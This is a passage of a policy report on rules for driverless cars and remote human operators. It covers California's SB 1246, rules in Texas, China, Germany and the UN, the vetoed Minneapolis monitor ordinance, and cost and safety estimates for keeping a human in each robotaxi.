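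Officials can also order a company's whole fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company must direct its cars to do so within two minutes of receiving the order.

In California, a company that receives a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation by its autonomous car must respond within 72 hours, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. If the officer thought the car could have injured someone, the company must send the notice to the state within 24 hours.

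The notice carries no set fine. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers. Police need not send the state a copy, so the state learns of a violation from the company that committed it. The California Assembly Transportation Committee points out that officers have no clear way to check whether the notice arrived.

Before April 2026, California regulators could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. They can now also shrink its fleet, restrict where and when it runs, or require a test driver or support worker in the vehicle under certain conditions. The state can therefore require a person on board when a company's cars have had problems, but companies in good standing may operate without one.

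The state now also collects data on immobilised cars, but its definition excludes most of Waymo's long stops during the blackout. A car counts as immobilised only if it stops in an active lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, in person or remotely. Nearly all of the long stops that day ended when the car drove on by itself, so Waymo would have had to report at most about 60 of them.

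### Fines for blocking an ambulance

Governor Gavin Newsom signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. A city or county can then sue a company whose car interferes with emergency services for more than 30 minutes, and a court may fine the company up to $10,000 per vehicle.

The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, not when the car gets in the way. When a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance during the blackout, staff first called the company at 5:28 p.m. If they had asked for a technician in that call, Waymo would have faced this fine only if the car was still interfering after 5:58. Even then, the court could consider circumstances outside the company's control, such as the power cut.

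Companies will have to dispatch a technician immediately when a car is blocking traffic or an official requests one, or face a fine of up to $5,000. That is small for a company of Waymo's size, so the duties may matter more than the fine. The technician must be able to drive the car away or tow it. If a fault immobilises much of a fleet, the company must tell the city where the cars are. If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral so that people can push it.

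SB 1246 also addresses the backlog of requests that held up Waymo's cars. A company will need enough remote staff to respond immediately to every request for help, unless the wider mobile network has failed. That amounts to the reserve staffing Koopman argues for, although the law does not define "immediately" in seconds. The $5,000 and $10,000 fines do not cover breaches of this duty, and the state would enforce it mainly by refusing to renew or expand the permit of a company that could not certify compliance.

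An earlier version of the bill required one remote worker for every three robotaxis, and an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1246* describes a change to one for every five. A fleet of 1,000 cars would have needed 333 people on duty under the first ratio and 200 under the second. At the ratio Waymo reported in February, one agent for every 43 cars, it would need about 23. The final law contains no ratio. That is sensible insofar as a ratio would penalize a company whose cars seldom need help, but outsiders could have checked a ratio much more easily than they can check whether staffing is sufficient.

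The law's restriction on foreign staff also became narrower. Its preamble declares that people who remotely control a car or provide "remote input" must be in the United States, to avoid longer transmission delays, but the binding section applies only to remote drivers. Waymo's agents in the Philippines can continue working because they are remote assistants. The text requires only a licence that is valid for driving in California, although SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the rule as requiring a US licence.

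### Other states and the federal government

Texas law does not require a vehicle to have a licensed human operator while its automated driving system is engaged. In 2026, the state began requiring companies to obtain authorisation for commercial driverless service, which it grants largely on the basis of their own statements that the vehicles can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Companies must also give emergency services a plan that explains how to reach their support staff. Arizona has a similar system, and neither state requires a remote person to approve a manoeuvre. New York, by contrast, still required a licensed person in the driver's seat in early 2026.

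The federal government regulates vehicles and leaves driver licensing to the states. Its safety standards therefore affect whether a car must have a steering wheel more than whether a person must be in the driver's seat. Since 2022, the occupant-protection standards have allowed for cars with no manual controls. A manufacturer whose design fails another standard can apply for an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

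In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise that limit to 100,000, but the Senate never voted on its own version. House members took up a new bill with the same purpose in early 2026. After questioning the seven companies, Senator Markey promised a bill on remote operators. It could set a national standard for delay or location, which the states have so far mostly left unregulated.

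Older federal rules can also require a person by accident. Someone must place warning devices on the road behind a broken-down truck within ten minutes, and a truck with an empty cab has no one to do it. In October 2025 the federal trucking regulator granted a temporary waiver that let Aurora use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

### China's remote safety officers

China has the strictest numerical rule of the places compared here. In trial guidelines issued in December 2023, the transport ministry required a driver or safety officer aboard automated buses and most automated taxis. A fully automated taxi may run without either aboard in a designated area if the city government agrees, but the company must have at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. California's legislators considered the same ratio and dropped it.

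City governments decide much of the rest. They typically let a company move its safety officer from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and then to a remote desk, as its testing record grows. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations were the first in China to provide for cars with no driver at all, on roads the city selects.

One remote officer for every three cars could answer ordinary requests quickly. That staffing level would have helped much less when many of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in 2026, if the cars had lost contact with remote staff.

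China has also tightened its rules for cars that a driver must supervise. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi car that had been using driver assistance shortly before it crashed. The industry ministry then told carmakers to stop exaggerating what such systems could do and to control software updates more strictly. In December 2025, it approved the first two Level 3 models for use on specified roads, with a person ready to take over.

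### The driver in international law

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most of Europe, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. According to a Bundestag research paper (2018), this made Level 3 driving unlawful, or at least legally doubtful, in Germany until the law changed in 2016 and 2017. An amendment to the convention took effect in Germany in March 2016, but it still assumed a driver who could override the system or switch it off.

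Since July 2022, Article 34 bis of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic has treated the requirement for a driver as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's technical rules and its laws on operation. The article applies only within that country, so permission to run a driverless shuttle in Hamburg does not cover a trip into Denmark. Each government can still require a supervisor, a hotline or a person in the seat. The United States and China are not parties to the convention.

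The United Nations has also written common rules for approving autonomous vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them in June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says a maker will have to present a safety case and run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says the rules cover vehicles with no user ready to take over.

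There are two parallel texts, because countries such as the United States and China do not belong to the agreement under which European states recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The text for that agreement, draft Regulation No. 185, cannot become binding before late January 2027. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), the Secretary-General received it on 28 July, and member countries have six months from the notice to object. Even once binding, the regulation will govern only whether a vehicle is safe enough to approve, and national law will still determine who must oversee the vehicle on the road.

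### Reachable, but rarely in charge

| Where | Required person | Location | Required power over the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driverless | Technical supervisor | May be remote | Switch off the automation; approve a way past when the vehicle is stuck |
| Germany, remotely driven | Remote driver | Control station | Steer, brake and accelerate |
| California, driverless | Remote operator whom emergency services can reach in 30 seconds | May be abroad; remote drivers must be in the US from July 2028 | Stop the car, or have it moved as an official directs |
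| Texas, driverless | Support contact for emergency services | Not specified | Not specified |
| China, fully automated taxi | One safety officer for every three cars, if remote | In the car, or remote with the city's consent | Respond in an emergency |

Nearly all these rules require someone to be reachable, but few require anyone to approve the car's decisions. Even Germany requires approval only when a vehicle has stopped because it cannot legally continue. This matches what a person can realistically do remotely.

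The rules are weakest where a moving car misreads the scene and does not request help. When Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes, neither the supervisor required in Germany nor the hotline required in California would have stopped the first car from entering.

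## What would follow from requiring a human in every car?

Requiring a person in every robotaxi would probably lead to more injuries where the software is as good as Waymo's, because some trips would go back to ordinary drivers. It could prevent serious crashes where the software is weak or has never been used in local conditions such as snow. The rule would protect some drivers' jobs, but it could take a service away from people whom human drivers sometimes refuse to carry. Minneapolis came close to adopting such a rule in October 2026.

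### Minneapolis, Boston and the truck bills

The Minneapolis ordinance would have put a licensed driver in every robotaxi as a safety monitor. The monitor would have had "immediate access to controls for steering, braking, and acceleration" and earned at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026). The policy, called "Workers Drive Minneapolis", would have covered Waymo, Zoox and Tesla's Cybercab (KYMA, *Minneapolis Mayor vetoes new robotaxi rules*, 2026). The council passed it, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October, seven members voted to override the veto, two fewer than needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

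Supporters talked most about jobs. Council member Jamal Osman argued that drivers spend their earnings in Minneapolis, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley" (MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Supporters also cited safety and wanted some rule in place because Minnesota has no rules written for driverless cars.

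It is unclear whether a Minnesota city may make such rules. Frey wanted the state to act first, and a spokesperson called the ordinance "a bait for the state to come in and pre-empt us", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Pre-emption was a realistic worry, since a state bill described by the trade magazine Mass Transit would have stopped cities from setting their own limits or fees.

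Since 2025, Boston has debated a stricter proposal that would ban driverless cars until the city has studied their effect on ride-hail drivers' jobs, and would require a human operator in each car after that (Claims Journal, 2025). Councillors held hearings in October 2025 but did not vote. Massachusetts politics favour the drivers. The governor's office dropped a provision legalising driverless ride services after a union representing more than 70,000 drivers objected, according to a Boston Globe report cited in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026).

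In 2023, California's legislature passed AB 316, a bill supported by the Teamsters that would have required a human operator aboard any autonomous vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed it, saying the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could already regulate autonomous trucks. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, a year later.

Waymo called the Minneapolis ordinance a "de facto ban", though the text did not forbid automated cars and Waymo was already testing there with people behind the wheel. Tesla carried paying passengers in Austin for months with monitors aboard. But Zoox and Tesla designed their purpose-built robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, so a monitor riding in one would not have had the controls the ordinance required. Waymo's current cars have those controls, so the obstacle for Waymo would be the cost of the monitors' wages.

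### What a monitor would cost

The minimum wage in Minneapolis is a little over $16 an hour, and payroll taxes and insurance might bring the cost of a monitor earning that wage to $18. If the car averages 15 miles per hour, including stops, the monitor adds $1.20 to the cost of each mile. A robotaxi also drives empty between passengers. If 60% of its miles are paid, the monitor costs $2 per paid mile.

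Pay for ride-hail drivers gives a rough comparison. City of Minneapolis' *Ward 2 updates* discusses a 2024 plan, later superseded by state law, to pay them $1.27 a mile plus $0.51 a minute. A mile at 15 miles per hour takes four minutes, so the driver would have earned $3.31 and paid for the car and fuel out of that. A robotaxi company that paid a monitor $2 for that mile would have $1.31 left for the vehicle, its sensors, the depot and the remote staff before its ride cost more than the human driver's.

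A monitored robotaxi might therefore match an Uber on price, but it could hardly charge less. The phrase "de facto ban" exaggerates what the ordinance said, but a company seeking profit might well treat it as a ban. A service with other aims may accept the cost of keeping a person in the car. goMARTI, an automated transit service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, kept a person in the driver's seat, according to MPR News (2025).

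Monitors look expensive relative to the crashes they could prevent in Waymo's cars. At $1.20 a mile, monitoring all 271.3 million driverless miles would have cost about $326 million. That would have been $109 million per crash if monitors had prevented all three serious crashes, or $1.8 million per crash if they had prevented all 183 injury crashes, though no monitor can stop another driver from rear-ending a robotaxi. For comparison, Goodall cites a figure of $9.4 million that US transport officials used as the value of preventing a death. The calculation leaves out harms that crash counts miss, such as blocking an ambulance or passing a stopped school bus, which a monitor would be good at preventing.

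For trucks, the operator's wage matters less than the limit on driving hours. An operator who costs $35 an hour adds about $0.64 a mile at 55 miles per hour. But federal rules let a truck driver drive for only 11 hours before a long rest. If the same limit applied to an operator, a truck that could have run for 20 hours and covered 1,100 miles would have to stop after 605 miles, unless it carried a second operator. The safety case for an operator is also harder to dismiss for trucks than for cars, since a heavy truck does far more damage and Aurora has no published crash record like Waymo's. But an operator's attention is most likely to fail during hours of uneventful freeway driving.

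### What replaces the driverless trip

The effect on safety depends mostly on how people travel when driverless cars are unavailable or cost more. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes over its 271.3 million miles than average human drivers would have had, or 0.2 fewer per million miles. At 4 million miles a week, roughly what its fleet was driving in February, that is 0.8 fewer a week, or about 42 a year. The table applies the same method to other replacements for driverless cars. It assumes that robotaxis drive 40% of their miles without passengers, that ride-hail drivers would drive as many miles without passengers, and that people in their own cars would drive no empty miles.

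| What replaces 4 million driverless miles | Serious crashes per week | Injury crashes per week |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hail drivers, same mileage | 0.8 more | 12 more |
| People driving their own cars | 0.5 more | 6 more |
| The same robotaxis with monitors | Unknown; at best 0.04 fewer | Unknown; at best 3 fewer |
| Buses that run anyway, or no trip | 0.04 fewer | 3 fewer |

The table's first row assumes that the replacement drivers are average. Professionals may well be better, but some replacement drivers would be worse. A person who drives home drunk because no affordable ride was available adds far more risk than the table shows. *'Attack on our way of life'* (Cristantiello, 2025) reports that the Massachusetts director of Mothers Against Drunk Driving spoke in favor of robotaxis at the Boston hearing.

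Nobody can fill in the monitor row the same way, because the crash rate of good software with a monitor depends on how many of the software's remaining errors the monitor catches and how often the monitor intervenes wrongly. No company has published either number for a mature fleet, and averaging the software's crash rate with the human rate would not give the answer. The only firm figure is the most crashes monitors could prevent, which is all the crashes the cars have. For serious crashes, that is about one every 23 weeks.

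That limit is enough to work out when a monitor rule would increase crashes. Even if monitors prevented every crash, the rule would increase serious crashes if it sent more than about 5% of the miles back to average ride-hail drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, those drivers would have 58 serious crashes, against 3 for the cars without monitors, so the threshold is 3/58. Because the count of three is so small, the true threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. For injury crashes of any severity, the threshold is 183/1,024, or 18%. If monitors prevented only half of the crashes, these thresholds would roughly halve.

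An extra $2 per paid mile would very likely reduce trips by more than 5%, though some of those passengers would take a bus or stay at home. The arithmetic holds only for software with Waymo's safety record, on streets like the ones Waymo already serves. In a fleet like Cruise's in 2023, a human would have had many more errors to catch, and losing trips would have reduced safety much less. Minneapolis also gets a lot of snow, unlike the five areas that Waymo's figures come from.

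### RAND's case against waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by the RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Groves, examines a similar trade-off. It compares road deaths if automated cars are released once they are 10% safer than the average driver with deaths if release waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covers hundreds of possible futures, which vary in such things as how fast the software improves and how quickly people adopt the cars. Early release saved more lives over the first years in nearly all of these futures, and over several decades in all of them. In some, it saved hundreds of thousands more lives over the long run.

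Most of such a difference has to come from how the cars improve after release, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads. Cars that are 10% safer and drive a tenth of all miles would save 400 lives a year, so releasing them five years sooner would save 2,000. Now suppose the extra road experience also means that the cars become 75% safer and drive half of all miles three years sooner. They would then save 15,000 lives a year, which over three years is about 44,000 more than the first cars would have saved. Kalra and Groves argue that experience on real roads is one of the main ways the software improves. If it improved just as fast in simulation or supervised testing, the case for early release would be much weaker.

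The model also assumes that cars are known to be 10% safer when they are released, which nobody can know at that point. A year earlier, Kalra and Susan Paddock had calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no worse than human drivers'. Showing a 10% improvement would take billions of miles. A regulator who aimed for 10% better could easily approve cars that were 10% worse. One bad crash can also set adoption back, as it did when Cruise withdrew its cars in 2023.

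RAND's argument applies only partly to a rule requiring a human monitor. Monitored cars still collect road experience, so the software can keep learning, though at $1.20 a mile companies would send out fewer cars. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes already exceeds the lower of the two cautious thresholds, 75%, but not the higher one, 90%. However, RAND's model counts deaths, and Waymo's record is still too short to judge those. The choice RAND described in 2017 now mainly concerns newer companies and unfamiliar conditions.

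### Drivers' jobs

Requiring a human monitor in every car protects drivers because robotaxi companies like Waymo would either stay away, leaving drivers their passengers, or need people to sit in the cars. At 15 miles per hour, four million miles a week would take about 267,000 hours of monitoring, or nearly 6,700 full-time jobs. By comparison, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time. The companies might not hire displaced drivers for those jobs, and the work would be dull watching, which people do badly.

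Robotaxis threaten drivers' work, but national forecasts of their growth over the next few years are modest. Rogelberg reports that Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to have about 8% of the US ride-hail market by 2030, up from less than 1% in 2025. If total demand did not grow, human drivers would lose less than a twelfth of their trips. But robotaxis are concentrated in a few cities, and drivers there could lose far more. Some workers expect automation to spread beyond ride-hailing. Michael Scarpa, a DHL driver and Teamsters member, asked "when does it stop?" at the time of the Boston hearing.

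Paying for a person in every car is an expensive way to protect incomes. In February Waymo's 3,000 cars were each covering about 69,000 miles a year, so monitors would have cost about $83,000 a year per car. Minnesota state senator Scott Dibble's bill, SF 4168, would instead charge a fee on each vehicle to fund programmes for displaced workers, according to Our Streets (2026), a Minnesota advocacy group. A fee of $5,000 a year, for example, would give drivers some help at about a seventeenth of the cost and leave the cars cheap enough to run. Drivers may still reasonably prefer the monitor rule, because a retraining programme is worth less to many of them than the job they have, and a later legislature can spend the fee on something else.

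The same bill would make a company prove to an independent tester that its cars can handle snow, ice and poor visibility before they run without a driver. This would keep a human monitor in the car while its ability to handle those conditions is still unproven, when a monitor is most useful.

### Riders whom drivers turn away

Blind people have some of the strongest reasons to oppose requiring a human monitor in every car. Greg Donnelly, who runs the Carroll Center for the Blind near Boston, told the city's councillors that human drivers "routinely" refuse blind riders. Stephen Yerardi of the National Federation of the Blind of Massachusetts put unemployment among blind people at 65% to 80%, depending on the study, and said easier travel could make more jobs accessible. KLFD's *Minnesota legislators debate self-driving car laws* reports that Corbb O'Connor, the federation's Minnesota president,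 made a similar case to state legislators.

A paid monitor would not necessarily bring back ride refusals, since the company's software would assign the rides and the company could discipline an employee who turned away a guide dog. The greater risk is that the service becomes too expensive or is never offered. BikeMN, a cycling group that supports a cautious approach, thinks the benefit would be largest for people with no good options now, such as rural residents who can no longer drive. Rural areas are also where a company has the lowest profit margins and would leave first.

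A person in the car can help passengers in ways that software can't. Alfred Potter, a ride-hail driver in Boston, described taking a 90-year-old man home from the hospital and finding him somewhere to relieve himself on the way. Passengers who need help getting to the door or folding a wheelchair would also lose that help without a driver. A city could require a share of rides to come with a trained attendant, which would cost much less than putting a monitor in every car. It would also do more for these passengers, because an attendant doesn't have to watch the road.

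### Traffic

A human monitor takes up no extra road space and could have driven a stalled robotaxi out of the way of the traffic behind it during the San Francisco blackout. Abby O'Brien, a Boston paramedic, told councillors that cars which freeze in front of an ambulance could "delay our lifesaving measures and kill people".

Requiring a monitor would affect traffic mainly by raising the price of rides. Cheap driverless rides would draw some people away from buses, and the cars would add traffic by driving empty between passengers. A monitor rule would prevent some of that traffic by making each ride more expensive, as a road toll would, but the extra money would go to the monitors. The rule would also add as much to the cost of a mile on an empty street at 3 a.m. as to a mile in rush hour. A congestion charge could be high when roads are full and zero when they are not, and it could apply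 to human-driven cars as well.

### Public opinion

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Pew reported that 5% had ever ridden in one, so most of those who were uncomfortable had never tried it. People may become more comfortable as more of them ride in driverless cars, or less comfortable after a bad crash.

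People's discomfort with riding in driverless cars is also a poor guide to what they want the law to require. A nervous passenger can order a different car, but a pedestrian who distrusts driverless cars still has to share the street with them. For passengers, companies could offer a human monitor for a fee. At $2 a mile, the monitor would add about $10 to a five-mile trip, and the number of people who paid would show how many think the reassurance is worth that price.
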